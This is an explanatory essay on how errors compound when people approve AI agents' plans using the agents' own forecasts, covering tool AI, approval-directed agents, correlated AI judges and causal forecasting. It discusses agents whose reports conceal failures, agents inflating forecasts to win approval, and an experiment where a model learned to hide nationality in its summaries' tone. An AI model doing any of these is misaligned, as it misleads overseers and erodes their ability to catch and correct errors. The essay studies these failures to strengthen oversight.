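# How errors compound when people approve AI plans using AI-generated forecasts

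## What it means to approve a plan on the AI's own forecast

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that takes a goal in ordinary words, works out steps towards it and carries them out with software tools. A wrong step can delete data or spend money, so many organisations make the agent ask a person first. That person, the *reviewer*, sees a *plan*, which is a course of action that the AI proposes and the reviewer may approve or refuse. The plan often comes with the AI's own prediction of how it will turn out. Such a prediction, when it includes probabilities, is a *consequence forecast*. If the reviewer has little else to go on, the approval is about as reliable as the forecast.

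People tend to approve whole plans because they can't keep up with each individual action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving every action in a long chain as impossible. It recommends that people instead make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible the action is.

### The steps, in one case

Take an invented hospital that wants to move its booking database to a new server and gives the job to an agent.

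1. The agent generates candidate plans: copy everything in one night, move one clinic at a time over a fortnight, or run the old and new databases side by side for a month.
2. It forecasts the consequences of each, such as lost records, hours of downtime and cost.
3. It puts one forward. Here it proposes the overnight copy and forecasts a 97% chance of no lost records. The reviewer may never learn how many other plans there were.
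4. The reviewer, the hospital's data manager, approves or refuses.
5. The agent runs the plan, and changes it when it meets something unexpected.
6. Someone records the result. Often that is the agent again, which counts the rows in the new database, compares the total with the old one and reports that no records were lost.

Step 4 is the only step certain to involve a person, and the value of their approval depends on what happens before and after it. If the agent has already wiped the old server by the time it asks, the data manager has received a notification and has no control, in the terms of *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). Step 5 creates a different problem. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of how scientists supervise agents, describes a "goal-plan-execution gap," in which the agent can misread the goal when it writes the plan and can depart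 from the plan when it carries it out. What the agent does to the hospital's systems may therefore differ from the plan the data manager approved.

Step 6 matters because people would later use the record of results to decide whether to trust this agent's 97% forecasts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists reports that conceal failures among the known faults of agents. If no one checks such a report before it goes into the record, a bad forecast counts as a good one.

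### Tool AI and the reply to it

The idea predates today's AI agents. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a research group that worked on the dangers of very capable AI. Karnofsky argued that the group had overlooked "tool AI", a safer design than an agent. Both an agent and a tool calculate which action would score best on some measure. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool reports it to the user, along with its likely intermediate outcomes and other high-scoring actions, and lets the user choose. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look again. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect "intentional trickery or manipulation" from such a program, because it isn't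 instructed to bring anything about.

The year before, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had discussed the same topic by email, and Karnofsky wrote the design as a few lines of mock code. For each possible action, one function predicts the outcome and a second scores that outcome for the user. The program then reports the best-scoring action. Asked which part was worrying, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, named the prediction function. He also pointed out that turning the tool into an agent would take only a trivial "master program" that keeps querying the predictor and acts on the answers. A reviewer who approves whatever the tool reports in effect plays the same role as that program.

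Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). The reply counts four components that the mock code names without explaining: one that grasps what the user wants, one that models the world, one that finds good plans without trying every plan, and one that explains the result to the user. The last bears most directly on approval. Ask the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, and the true answer is a search tree of billions of positions. Ask a planning system why a certain DNA sequence will yield a protein that cures cancer, and people cannot verify for themselves even that the protein will fold as predicted. (A laboratory could make the protein and test it. That is a real check, but it comes from outside the explanation.)

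Yudkowsky argued that requiring plans people can understand, the obvious fix, moves the problem elsewhere. Suppose the program chooses its reports to make the user's resulting beliefs accurate. In one commenter's example, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program answers that death is certain and near, the patient commits suicide, and the prediction comes true at no cost. If the program instead chooses reports for the goodness of the final result, it may report something false because believing it would lead the user to a result that scores well. These examples assume a far more capable optimiser than a database agent, and Yudkowsky did not claim that any one of them was certain to happen. But even without that capability, a forecast shown to a decision-maker influences the decision. Yudkowsky also conceded that he had made little progress in stating precisely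 what is gained when a human approves an AI's suggestion.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) no longer treated the distinction between tools and agents as the likely reason why experts seemed unworried. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, the longer account behind that post, also gives technical reasons. Deep learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its answers, and they may make effective agents easier to build than effective tools. Karnofsky still thought the tool approach had some potential. But the 2012 argument relied on a transparent calculation behind the report, which the data manager does not have.

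### Approval-directed agents

In *Approval directed agents* (2014), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes an agent called Arthur, which estimates how highly a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. It predicts Hugh's judgement, whereas a tool predicts what will happen in the world. The decisions are automated so that Hugh does not need to be present for most of them.

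Christiano acknowledged that this approach limits the quality of decisions, because Arthur does something only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, and the weaker judge sets the limit. In return, mistakes should be mild. If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, the agent behaves lackadaisically rather than pursuing a distorted goal with full force. Christiano also noted that Hugh may overrate an action he does not understand, and an agent that maximises his ratings may find that action and take it.

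The way an overseer rates actions matters as much as whether he rates them at all. In Christiano's example, an AI, Arthur, thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that his overseer, Hugh, knows for certain whether it is safe. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, Arthur drives across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action and the ratings don't reflect how bad a collapse would be. Hugh should give a high rating only to what was sensible given what Arthur knew, or mark down a wrong crossing very heavily and excess caution only slightly. Similarly, a forecast of a 97% chance of no lost records doesn't show how bad the outcome could be if the other 3% includes losing every cancer appointment for a month.

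*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a current version of the idea, a training method from Google DeepMind that rewards an agent for each step according to how useful an overseer expects the step to be, never according to its actual outcome. The paper ranks ways of forming that expectation, roughly from safest to least safe. Near the top, the overseer makes the prediction. One place lower, the overseer delegates it to a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team, and must then worry about whether the predictor serves the overseer's purposes. That worry is greater in the hospital example because the stronger predictor also wrote the plan.

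One of their experiments shows how approval based on results can go wrong even when nobody has misstated anything. A language model had to rewrite loan applications as summaries that left out the applicant's nationality, and the loan decision was then based on the summary. The researchers had built the data so that using nationality would improve the score. When they based approval on running a frozen copy of the model forward and scoring its decision, the first model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. They confirmed this by swapping the nationality on otherwise identical applications. An overseer who relied on a correct forecast that such a summary would score well would have approved it, despite the hidden nationality. This is evidence about training, in a small artificial task. The full ranking is still partly conjecture, since *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*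 (2026) leaves approval based on outcomes simulated under the AI's own policy for later tests.

### What the design offers, and why the forecast is hard to check

This arrangement is attractive because the person keeps the decision and can refuse a plan for a reason nobody thought to write down. That removes the need to specify in advance everything the hospital cares about, which is among the hardest parts of handing work to a machine. Judging a plan is also usually easier than producing one, as Farquhar and colleagues observe. The law increasingly requires something similar. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight, including the ability to override a system's output.

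All of this assumes that the reviewer can tell a good forecast from a bad one. To check the 97% independently, the data manager would need to know the state of the old database, how the copying software behaves and the agent's record on similar jobs. The hospital brought in the agent partly to avoid that work. Reading the agent's working is seldom a substitute. In an example from Passi and Singh, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, in a log of 7,230 words, to answer one question about which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. Asking the agent to explain itself is quicker, but Passi and Singh consider such explanations an unreliable basis for an audit because they can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

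The plan may also have too little detail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the values the agent passes to its tools. For example, "Copy all tables overnight" reads the same whether or not the copying command silently skips entries with a damaged date field.

Even some experienced users rely on an agent's plan to judge its work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers and found that several assumed the plan accurately described what the agent had done and judged the output by how good the plan seemed. One developer estimated that about 10% of explanations were wrong and said, "It is very confident, so you don't get to know." The sample is small and 12 of the 17 worked at one company, so the study shows that some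 skilled people have this habit but not how common it is.

Even checking the outcome can miss a bad plan. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to average the walking speeds of a group of fruit flies, but it used one fly's data for all of them. That fly's speed was close to the average, so the answer fell within tolerance and passed until the team looked at the method. The hospital's row count can miss errors in the same way. If 400 bookings vanish and another 400 are copied twice, the totals still match.

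### Five terms

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If the agent gives each of 100 migrations a 97% chance of losing no records, and about 97 lose none, it is well calibrated at that level.

*Discrimination* is how well forecasts separate the plans that succeed from the plans that fail, and a forecaster can be calibrated without discriminating at all. Suppose 97 of 100 migrations succeed. An agent that gives each one a 97% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help a reviewer decide which to refuse. Another agent gives 90 of them a 100% chance, and all 90 succeed. It gives the other ten a 70% chance, and seven succeed. This agent is just as well calibrated, and the reviewer can use its forecasts to narrow the three failures down to those ten migrations.

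The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 97% forecast that no records will be lost scores (0.97 − 1)² = 0.0009 when none are lost and (0.97 − 0)² = 0.9409 when some are. Over the 100 migrations, the first agent averages 0.0291 and the second 0.021. This difference is small even though the second agent's forecasts are much more useful, as is common when failures are rare.

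*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or rely on the absence of a warning, without enough independent checking. For example, a data manager might know that a contractor altered the bookings table last week but still approve the plan because the forecast is 97%. A manager might also skip the backup check because the agent raised no warning.

*Misreporting* is giving a forecast that differs from what the system's own information supports, in a direction that benefits the system. Suppose the hospital approves any plan with a forecast above 95%, and the agent reports 97% when its information supports 90%. Training that rewards approved plans could produce this gap without any intent to deceive. If the agent's information did support 97%, but that figure was wrong, the agent would be miscalibrated rather than misreporting. The data manager sees the same number in both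 cases. Getting a system to report what its information supports is a separate research problem, called eliciting latent knowledge.

### Where error enters

Error can enter the hospital's approval in four places. The forecast may be wrong because the agent knows too little about the old database. Selection can also inflate the forecast. If the agent compared twenty plans and proposed the one with the highest forecast, that forecast is probably too high, even if the twenty were accurate on average. The forecaster may also have an incentive to forecast high if high forecasts win approval. Finally, the data manager may approve a plan that a closer review would have stopped. These faults are not independent, because a reviewer who trusts high forecasts strengthens the incentive to produce them. The forecast and the review can therefore fail on the same plans, and together they may stop far fewer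 bad plans than their separate records would suggest.

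## How errors in the forecast and in the review combine

Errors can build up in an approval process in three ways. A flawed plan can get past both the forecast and the reviewer. Small errors about individual steps can add up to a large error about the whole plan. And a wrong report on one plan can become part of the evidence for the next forecast.

### Two checks on the same plan

In an example with invented numbers, an organisation's agents propose 1,000 plans a year, of which 100 are flawed. The *catch rate* of a check is the share of flawed plans it stops. The forecast flags 70 of the flawed plans and the reviewer refuses all 70, so the forecast's catch rate is 70%. A reviewer working without a forecast catches 60%.

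Without a forecast, 40 of the 100 flawed plans pass. With one, 30 flawed plans reach the reviewer looking safe, and if the reviewer catches 60% of those as well, 12 pass. Multiplying the two miss rates, 30% and 40%, gives the same result, but this is valid only if the checks are independent, so that the reviewer does as well on the plans the forecast missed as on flawed plans in general. If the reviewer catches only 15% of flawed plans that come with a reassuring forecast, about 26 pass. That is still fewer than with no forecast, but more than twice as many as the organisation expected.

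Which case applies can't be determined from the two separate catch rates. If the forecast catches 70% of flawed plans and the reviewer alone catches 60%, both could miss anywhere from 0 to 30 of every 100 flawed plans, even if the reviewer's behaviour never changes. An auditor therefore also needs the reviewer's catch rate on flawed plans that arrived with a reassuring forecast.

That rate can be low for two reasons. The reviewer may look less carefully because the forecast is good (automation bias), or the forecast may have missed the flaws that are hard for anyone to see, such as the damaged date field in the hospital's bookings table. In the second case, the reviewer would have missed the same plans without the forecast, so it did no harm but helped less than the multiplication implied. Giving the same plans to a second reviewer with the forecast hidden is one way to tell which reason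 applies. If that person also catches about 15%, the flaws are hard to see, but if they catch 60%, the forecast is probably making the first reviewer less careful.

### When a forecast does more harm than good

A weak forecast can let through more flawed plans than no forecast at all. Write *s* for the forecast's catch rate, *c*₀ for the reviewer's catch rate alone, and *c*₁ for the reviewer's catch rate after a reassuring forecast. Without the forecast, a share 1 − *c*₀ of the flawed plans passes. With it, the share is (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*₁). The forecast helps only if the second share is smaller than the first, which rearranges to:

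*s* > 1 − (1 − *c*₀) / (1 − *c*₁)

In the example, the forecast must catch more than 1 − 0.40/0.85, or about 53%, of flawed plans to reduce the number that pass. The example's forecast catches 70%, so it meets this requirement. If it caught only 40%, 60 of the 100 flawed plans would reach a reassured reviewer and 51 would pass, compared with 40 if the organisation had never introduced the forecast.

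The break-even point is zero if the reviewer's catch rate doesn't drop, and it rises to *c*₀ if a reassured reviewer catches nothing. So a forecast that catches more flawed plans than the reviewer would alone reduces the number that pass, no matter how complacent the reviewer becomes.

Improving the forecast may also achieve little if the reviewer becomes less careful as a result. Suppose the forecast catches 50 of 100 flawed plans (*s* = 50%), and the reviewer, who knows the forecast is mediocre, catches 50% of the rest. Then 25 flawed plans pass. If a better model raises *s* to 70% but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 15% of the rest, about 26 pass.

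The formula counts plans, so it doesn't measure how bad each one is. It also leaves out good plans refused because of false warnings, and it assumes that the reviewer acts on every warning. If the reviewer overrides some warnings, *s* should count only the flawed plans that the warnings stop.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, reached a similar result with a fuller model of a person helped by a yes-or-no alert. They measured each party's sensitivity as the distance, in standard deviations, between the evidence for "problem" and "no problem". If the person and the alert each have a sensitivity of 1, their combined sensitivity is at most about 1.3. If the alert's sensitivity is only 0.5, the maximum is about 1.08, so even a person who uses the alert perfectly gains very little. A person who trusts this weak alert too much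 can do worse than without it, while one who trusts it too little loses only the small gain. When the alert is much better than the person, too little trust is the greater danger, because the pair then does worse than the alert would alone.

These are upper limits, because Meyer and Kuchar assumed that the person and the alert have unrelated information. That assumption doesn't hold for a data manager who knows the old database mainly through the agent's description of it. People also don't always trust the aid too much. In several of the laboratory experiments Meyer and Kuchar review, people gave the aid less weight than it deserved, so how far people follow machine predictions has to be measured.

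*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013), an older probability analysis, finds that weighing an aid's advice case by case helps only if the user can recognise when the aid or the user is likely to be wrong. A user who cannot do this would do better to always accept the advice or always ignore it. The analysis is deliberately simple, but it gives anyone who runs an approval process a reason to ask what the reviewer knows that would show when a forecast is unreliable.

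### Adding more judges

An organisation that worries about its reviewer can add more reviewers, and the cheapest ones to add are other AI models. Extra reviewers help more when the reviewers share fewer errors.

*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) offers a simple model of how these errors combine, called a decision circuit. It represents a procedure as a series of stages in which judges score the candidates and a rule determines which ones advance. A judge's score is the candidate's true quality plus two errors: a bias that persists from case to case, and noise that is new each time. Judges with similar training will have similar biases, and *r* is the correlation between their biases.

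Now average the scores of *k* judges. If one judge's bias has variance σ², the variance of the averaged bias is σ²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*]. For *n* judges with unrelated biases it would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Averaging twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 reduces bias only as much as averaging 12/10.9, or about 1.1, independent judges would. Adding more judges barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent judges, *n*, can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation. Noise does average out, falling in Arbuzov's example to 0.29 of one judge's noise, so the panel's scores become much steadier but stay almost as biased as one member's. If every judge on every possible panel has the same constant bias, averaging doesn't reduce it at all.

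Errors can also cancel. A language model that compares two plans may favour whichever it reads first, but averaging its scores from both orders removes that preference. A preference for longer plans remains, because swapping the order doesn't reverse it. An error may also affect one decision but not another. If an agent overstates every plan's chance of success by the same amount, the error doesn't change their ranking, but more plans will meet a fixed threshold such as the hospital's 95%.

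The judges in Arbuzov's model don't communicate, respond to incentives or learn. In an approval process, the reviewer reads the forecast, and training may have taught the forecaster what wins approval. The model can represent such influence only as a higher correlation, so it is a better fit for several AI models that each score a plan separately than for a person reading a forecast. Arbuzov hasn't estimated any of the bias parameters from a real panel. The model's only comparison with measured results, on how often two conference committees accept the same papers, includes no bias term.

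In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how far AI models' errors correlate by having models choose the better of two answers and comparing their choices with trusted labels. Ten small open-weight judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, so by the same formula they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors correlated at 0.56, making them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models share more of their errors. Getting a second opinion from a different company's model is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

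In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. People disagree on many of the items, but even on the clearest ones the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

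The effective number of judges measures independence, not accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five open-weight ones, the panel had an effective number of 3.8, and its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time. The three leading models had an effective number of only 1.4 but were right 93.3% of the time.

Suppose that, in the example of the 100 flawed plans, an AI model replaces the human reviewer, misses 40% of flawed plans, and makes errors that correlate with the forecaster's at the same 0.56. The chance that both miss a flawed plan is 0.30 × 0.40 plus 0.56 × √(0.30 × 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.60), or about 25%. About 25 flawed plans would therefore pass even without complacency, roughly as many as with the complacent human. Hossain and colleagues measured their correlation on pairs of answers, so the figure for plans could be higher or lower. It may well be higher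 if the reviewing model reads the forecaster's account of the situation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* says that a critic that receives the same misleading context "is not an external verifier."

### Errors along the steps of a plan

Suppose a plan has 50 steps, it works only if every step does, and the agent estimates that each step has a 99% chance of working. If the steps are independent, this implies a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that the whole plan works. If the true chance for each step is 97%, the plan's true chance is 22%. An error of two percentage points per step becomes an error of 39 points for the plan. The error would be hard to notice in single steps, because it means three failures in a hundred instead of one.

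| Steps in the plan | Chance of success at 99% per step | Chance of success at 97% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 74% |
| 50 | 61% | 22% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% |

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps gives a useful warning about long plans, but it doesn't reliably predict how they will turn out. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls this calculation a null model, meaning a baseline for comparing results, rather than a confirmed law. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) provides a clear counterexample. On workflows made of linked segments, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the segments when it tackled each alone. Multiplying that rate over 20 segments predicts about 35% success for the full chain, but the model achieved 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, since the benchmark doesn't recheck every intermediate result in a chain. The rest is probably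 real competence.

Other evidence shows that one mistake makes the next more likely. In the agent runs analysed in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), 3.0% of software engineering steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed an incorrect one. In tasks that involved operating a computer, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this difference may come from task difficulty rather than the first mistake, because hard tasks produce more errors throughout.

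This kind of clustering can mislead an auditor. Suppose a step fails 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. Over 50 steps, just under 5% of all steps are wrong. An auditor who applied that average to every step, as if the steps were independent, would expect about 9% of runs to be free of errors. The true share is 22%, because errors are concentrated in runs that have already gone wrong, and a run with no errors so far faces only a 3% risk at each step. *The Horizon Gap* describes a similar pattern, in which long runs tend either to go fine or to go badly wrong.

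A run that contains an error can still succeed if the agent notices and repairs the damage. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, 69.5% of the runs that contained a mistake never recovered to solve the task. If the other 30.5% is typical, the chance of success in the 50-step example rises from 22% to about 46%. In the simple model in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), survival over a long run depends mainly on how often the agent detects errors and recovers from them. A reviewer can therefore learn more by asking how the agent would discover a failed step and what it would do next than by asking for a more precise probability for each step.

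Some systems score a whole run by multiplying together the agent's own confidence at each step. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested whether such a score is informative by measuring how often a successful run scored higher than a failed one, where guessing would achieve 50%. Agents running on GPT-5.1 stated a confidence between 0 and 1 at every step, under three prompting methods, with 100 tasks per method on each benchmark. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the results looked excellent, with successful runs scoring higher than failed ones 90% to 96% of the time.

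Matsnev then replaced every stated confidence with a random number and multiplied those. The scores were 92% to 94%, better than the real confidences under two of the three methods. Dividing 1 by the number of steps did even better, at 96% to 99%. Failed ALFWorld runs are longer than successful ones, and multiplying more numbers below 1 gives a smaller result, so the product mostly reflected the number of steps. On WebShop, a shopping benchmark, the real confidences beat both substitutes by two to seven percentage points. On REAL, which uses copies of real websites, length explained little, but the product of the real confidences did no better than guessing under two of the three methods.

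(The formula printed in the paper takes a root of the product that depends on the number of steps. That should remove most of the effect of length from random numbers, so the reported scores fit a plain product better than the printed formula.)

The result matters even more for approving plans than for scoring finished runs. Nobody knows how long a run will be until it ends, and an agent that gets stuck takes extra steps that weren't in the plan. A score that works by counting those steps can't help a reviewer who has to decide before the run starts. Anyone offered a confidence score made by multiplying the confidence in each step should ask how it compares with the number of steps in the plan and with random numbers.

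### Errors carried into the next forecast

In the hospital example, 400 bookings were lost and another 400 were duplicated, but the agent reported that no records were lost. That report can make later forecasts worse in two ways.

The first way is through the data. Suppose the agent's next plan is to offer empty appointment slots to new patients. The 400 lost bookings now look like empty slots, so the agent forecasts that no patient will find their appointment taken. This forecast follows correctly from the agent's data, so a reviewer who checks the reasoning will find nothing wrong with it.

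The second way errors combine is through the track record. In another example with invented numbers, an agent carries out 100 plans in each round, and 20 fail. The agent reports every failure as a success. A person checks a random share of the results and corrects the record where necessary. The agent's next forecast is the success rate in the latest record. As the recorded success rate rises, the organisation checks a smaller share of the results.

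| Round | Plans that failed | Share of results a person checked | Failures in the record | Next forecast of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50% | 10 | 90% |
| 2 | 20 | 25% | 5 | 95% |
| 3 | 20 | 10% | 2 | 98% |

The forecast rises from 90% to 98% although the agent has not improved. If higher forecasts also make the reviewer less careful, more flawed plans will pass, and the real number of failures will grow as the recorded number shrinks. In this example, the organisation could easily correct the forecast by leaving unchecked reports out of the track record. Among the results that a person checked, the failure rate is the true 20% in every round (10 of 50, 5 of 25 and 2 of 10), though ten checks in the last round are too few for a precise estimate.

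Errors carry forward in much the same way in experiments with agents. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests agents on simulated scientific campaigns in which later stages build on earlier ones. Among campaigns that reached the end, the stronger of two models got the first stage right 81% to 85% of the time, but only 49% of the time for the fifth stage in one set of campaigns and 38% for the eighth stage in a set of longer campaigns. The later stages are no harder in isolation, but they depend on earlier findings, on records the agent has to keep and sometimes on its own earlier answers. In the five-stage set, about half of the campaigns with an error first went wrong at stage one or two.

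Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, tested what stops an error from spreading. They split arithmetic word problems among four agents in a row, each of which saw only the previous agent's output, and planted a wrong number in the first agent's output. Three of the four models then kept only 23% to 37% of the accuracy they had without the fault. When the later agents could also see the original problem, those models kept about 70%. The fourth model was already so inaccurate that the fault did not detectably lower its accuracy. On the model they studied most closely, showing the problem to just the next agent in line helped as much as showing it to all the later agents.

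They also compared two versions of an agent that inspected the work. The version that could see the original problem was more accurate by 36 to 61 percentage points, depending on the model. On two of the models, the inspector without the problem changed no answers. Passing along the full message history did not make up for leaving out the problem, because the history contained the fault too. These were small models doing arithmetic, and a human reviewer has outside knowledge that they lack. But a data manager who reads only the agent's report is much like the inspector that never saw the problem. A longer log from the agent may not help, but a backup of the old database would let the data manager look for the 400 missing bookings directly.

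## What the forecast must state

In the hospital example, the agent might write to the data manager: "The migration should finish overnight with minimal disruption, and there is a 97% chance of no lost records." Nobody could determine later whether this forecast was right, because "minimal disruption" could mean almost anything and the forecast sets no deadline for discovering lost records. The agent's own row count wouldn't settle the question, because it can miss lost bookings. The forecast also covers only one option, so the data manager can't tell whether a slower plan, or no plan, would be safer.

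Before reading any probability, a reviewer should check that the forecast includes:

- an event that someone could later confirm or rule out from evidence
- a date by which the event will or won't have happened, the same for every option
- a probability for the event or, for a quantity such as hours of downtime, a range and the chance that the result falls inside it
- the same figures for refusing the plan and for the main alternative
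- the worst outcomes the forecaster considered, each with its own probability, however small
- the name of the person who will judge the result, and the evidence they will use

The hospital could check this version of the forecast, which uses invented numbers. The hospital's records officer, who has no part in writing or approving the plan, will judge the forecast. On 31 December the officer will compare every booking in a sealed backup from 31 May with the live database and the log of staff edits, and will read the clinics' incident reports.

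| Outcome between 1 June and 31 December | Copy everything in one night | Move one clinic at a time | Refuse and keep the old server |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one booking from the backup is missing, duplicated or altered, and no staff edit explains it | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Hours in which clinics cannot open their bookings (80% range) | 1 to 6 | 3 to 10 | 0 to 30 |
| At least 100 patients lose an appointment because of a database fault | 2% | 0.5% | 4% |

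The forecast chance that the overnight copy goes well has fallen from 97% to 92% because the forecast now counts duplicated and altered bookings as failures and covers seven months. Refusing the plan is also risky because the old server could fail, so the forecast must cover a long enough period to include that risk. If the manufacturer stops issuing security updates in September, a forecast ending on 30 June would make refusal look safer than it is.

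The column headings should refer to approving the plan together with any changes the agent makes while carrying it out. Otherwise, an agent whose plan was going badly could change the plan and treat the original forecast as void.

### Observing an action and taking it

Each column of the table is a *conditional forecast*, a prediction of an outcome given that someone takes a named action. An agent can get these forecasts badly wrong even if its record of past migrations is accurate. Suppose the record holds 200 migrations, and engineers mostly used the overnight copy on tidy databases and the slower method on untidy ones. These are the invented numbers of migrations that lost no records:

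| Database | Overnight copy | One clinic at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 81 of 90 (90%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Untidy | 5 of 10 (50%) | 63 of 90 (70%) |
| All | 86 of 100 (86%) | 73 of 100 (73%) |

This record supports three different predictions. Someone who knows nothing about a migration should give it an 80% chance of success, because 159 of the 200 succeeded. This is P(Y), the probability of the outcome Y. Someone who hears that the engineers used the overnight copy should say 86%, partly because their choice suggests a tidy database. This is P(Y | X), the probability of Y given that one observes X. But if the engineers had used the overnight copy on all 200 databases, it would have worked on about 90% of the 100 tidy ones and 50% of the 100 untidy ones, or 70% overall. This is P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if someone does X.

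Approval needs P(Y | do(X)), because approving an overnight copy doesn't make the database tidy. The record seems to favour the overnight copy by 13 percentage points, yet the slower method is better on both kinds of database and would have succeeded 85% of the time if the engineers had always used it. (This calculation assumes that tidiness is the only thing that influenced both the engineers' choice and the result.)

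The blogger Dynomight makes the same point about vitamin D in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner and richer, and they smoke less. Randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin lowers the risk only a little, if at all.

The post, a critique of using betting markets to make decisions, quotes a 2013 warning by the economist Robin Hanson that applies directly to approval. A decision can reveal information that only the decision-maker had, and a forecast conditional on the decision will then include that information. Suppose 20 of every 100 migration plans would fail because of a damaged table. A careful data manager finds the damage in 18 of them, refuses those and approves the other 82, of which 80 succeed. An agent that has learned from this record can correctly forecast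 a 98% chance of success for an approved plan, because the manager's check removes most of the plans that would fail. If the manager takes the 98% as a reason to stop checking and approves everything, only 80% succeed.

Hanson argues in *Decision Selection Bias* that the two kinds of estimate differ only when the decision uses information that the forecast lacks. Dynomight disagrees about betting markets, arguing that the estimates can differ even if the decision depends only on prices, because each trader expects the others to know something. Hanson suggests making a small share of decisions at random and looking at the forecasts for those cases. A reviewer can similarly ask the agent what would happen if the plan had been approved by coin toss, since the result of a coin toss gives no information about the database.

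### Whether AI models predict the right outcome

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether language models make this distinction without help. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that predicts risk from past records in child welfare, healthcare and job training. In the child-welfare task, hotline staff need to know how likely a child is to be referred again if nobody investigates. But the records include children whom staff did investigate, some of whom were safer as a result. A risk model trained on all the records will therefore underestimate the danger to the children whom an investigation helps most. One acceptable solution was to train only on the cases that nobody investigated.

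When the prompt gave no guidance on this problem, the five newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote code for the right outcome in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of healthcare responses and 78% of employment responses. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did better on employment because that dataset is famous in research on cause and effect. The six older models never chose the right outcome in child welfare or healthcare, and chose it in 20% of employment responses.

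The newest models gave the right target in 448 of 450 responses when the prompt explained in ordinary language how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions. The older models did so in only slightly more than half of their responses. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the method, both groups reached at least 99%.

The explanations were an unreliable guide to the code. Without guidance, 57% of the newest models' child-welfare responses acknowledged in the text that past decisions had affected the outcomes but ignored the problem in the code. Most of these responses did say explicitly that their predictions did not apply to children left without an investigation. Of the older models' responses to the three prompts that described the setting, 8% made a misleading claim, nearly always that the code predicted the outcome without intervention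 when it did not.

An AI judge read the code without running it, though it agreed with a human author on 104 of 105 responses in the main check of the newest models. Writing a risk model also differs from forecasting one migration. Still, the agent's forecast for the hospital has the same weakness if it relies on past migrations that engineers chose to run overnight. The data manager should tell the agent how engineers chose them, and should ask which past cases produced the number rather than rely on the explanation that comes with it.

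### Forecasts that change what they predict

When people act on a forecast, their actions can make it wrong (a *self-defeating* forecast) or make it come true (a *self-fulfilling* one). *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that in some situations no correct forecast exists unless the forecaster states which action the forecast assumes.

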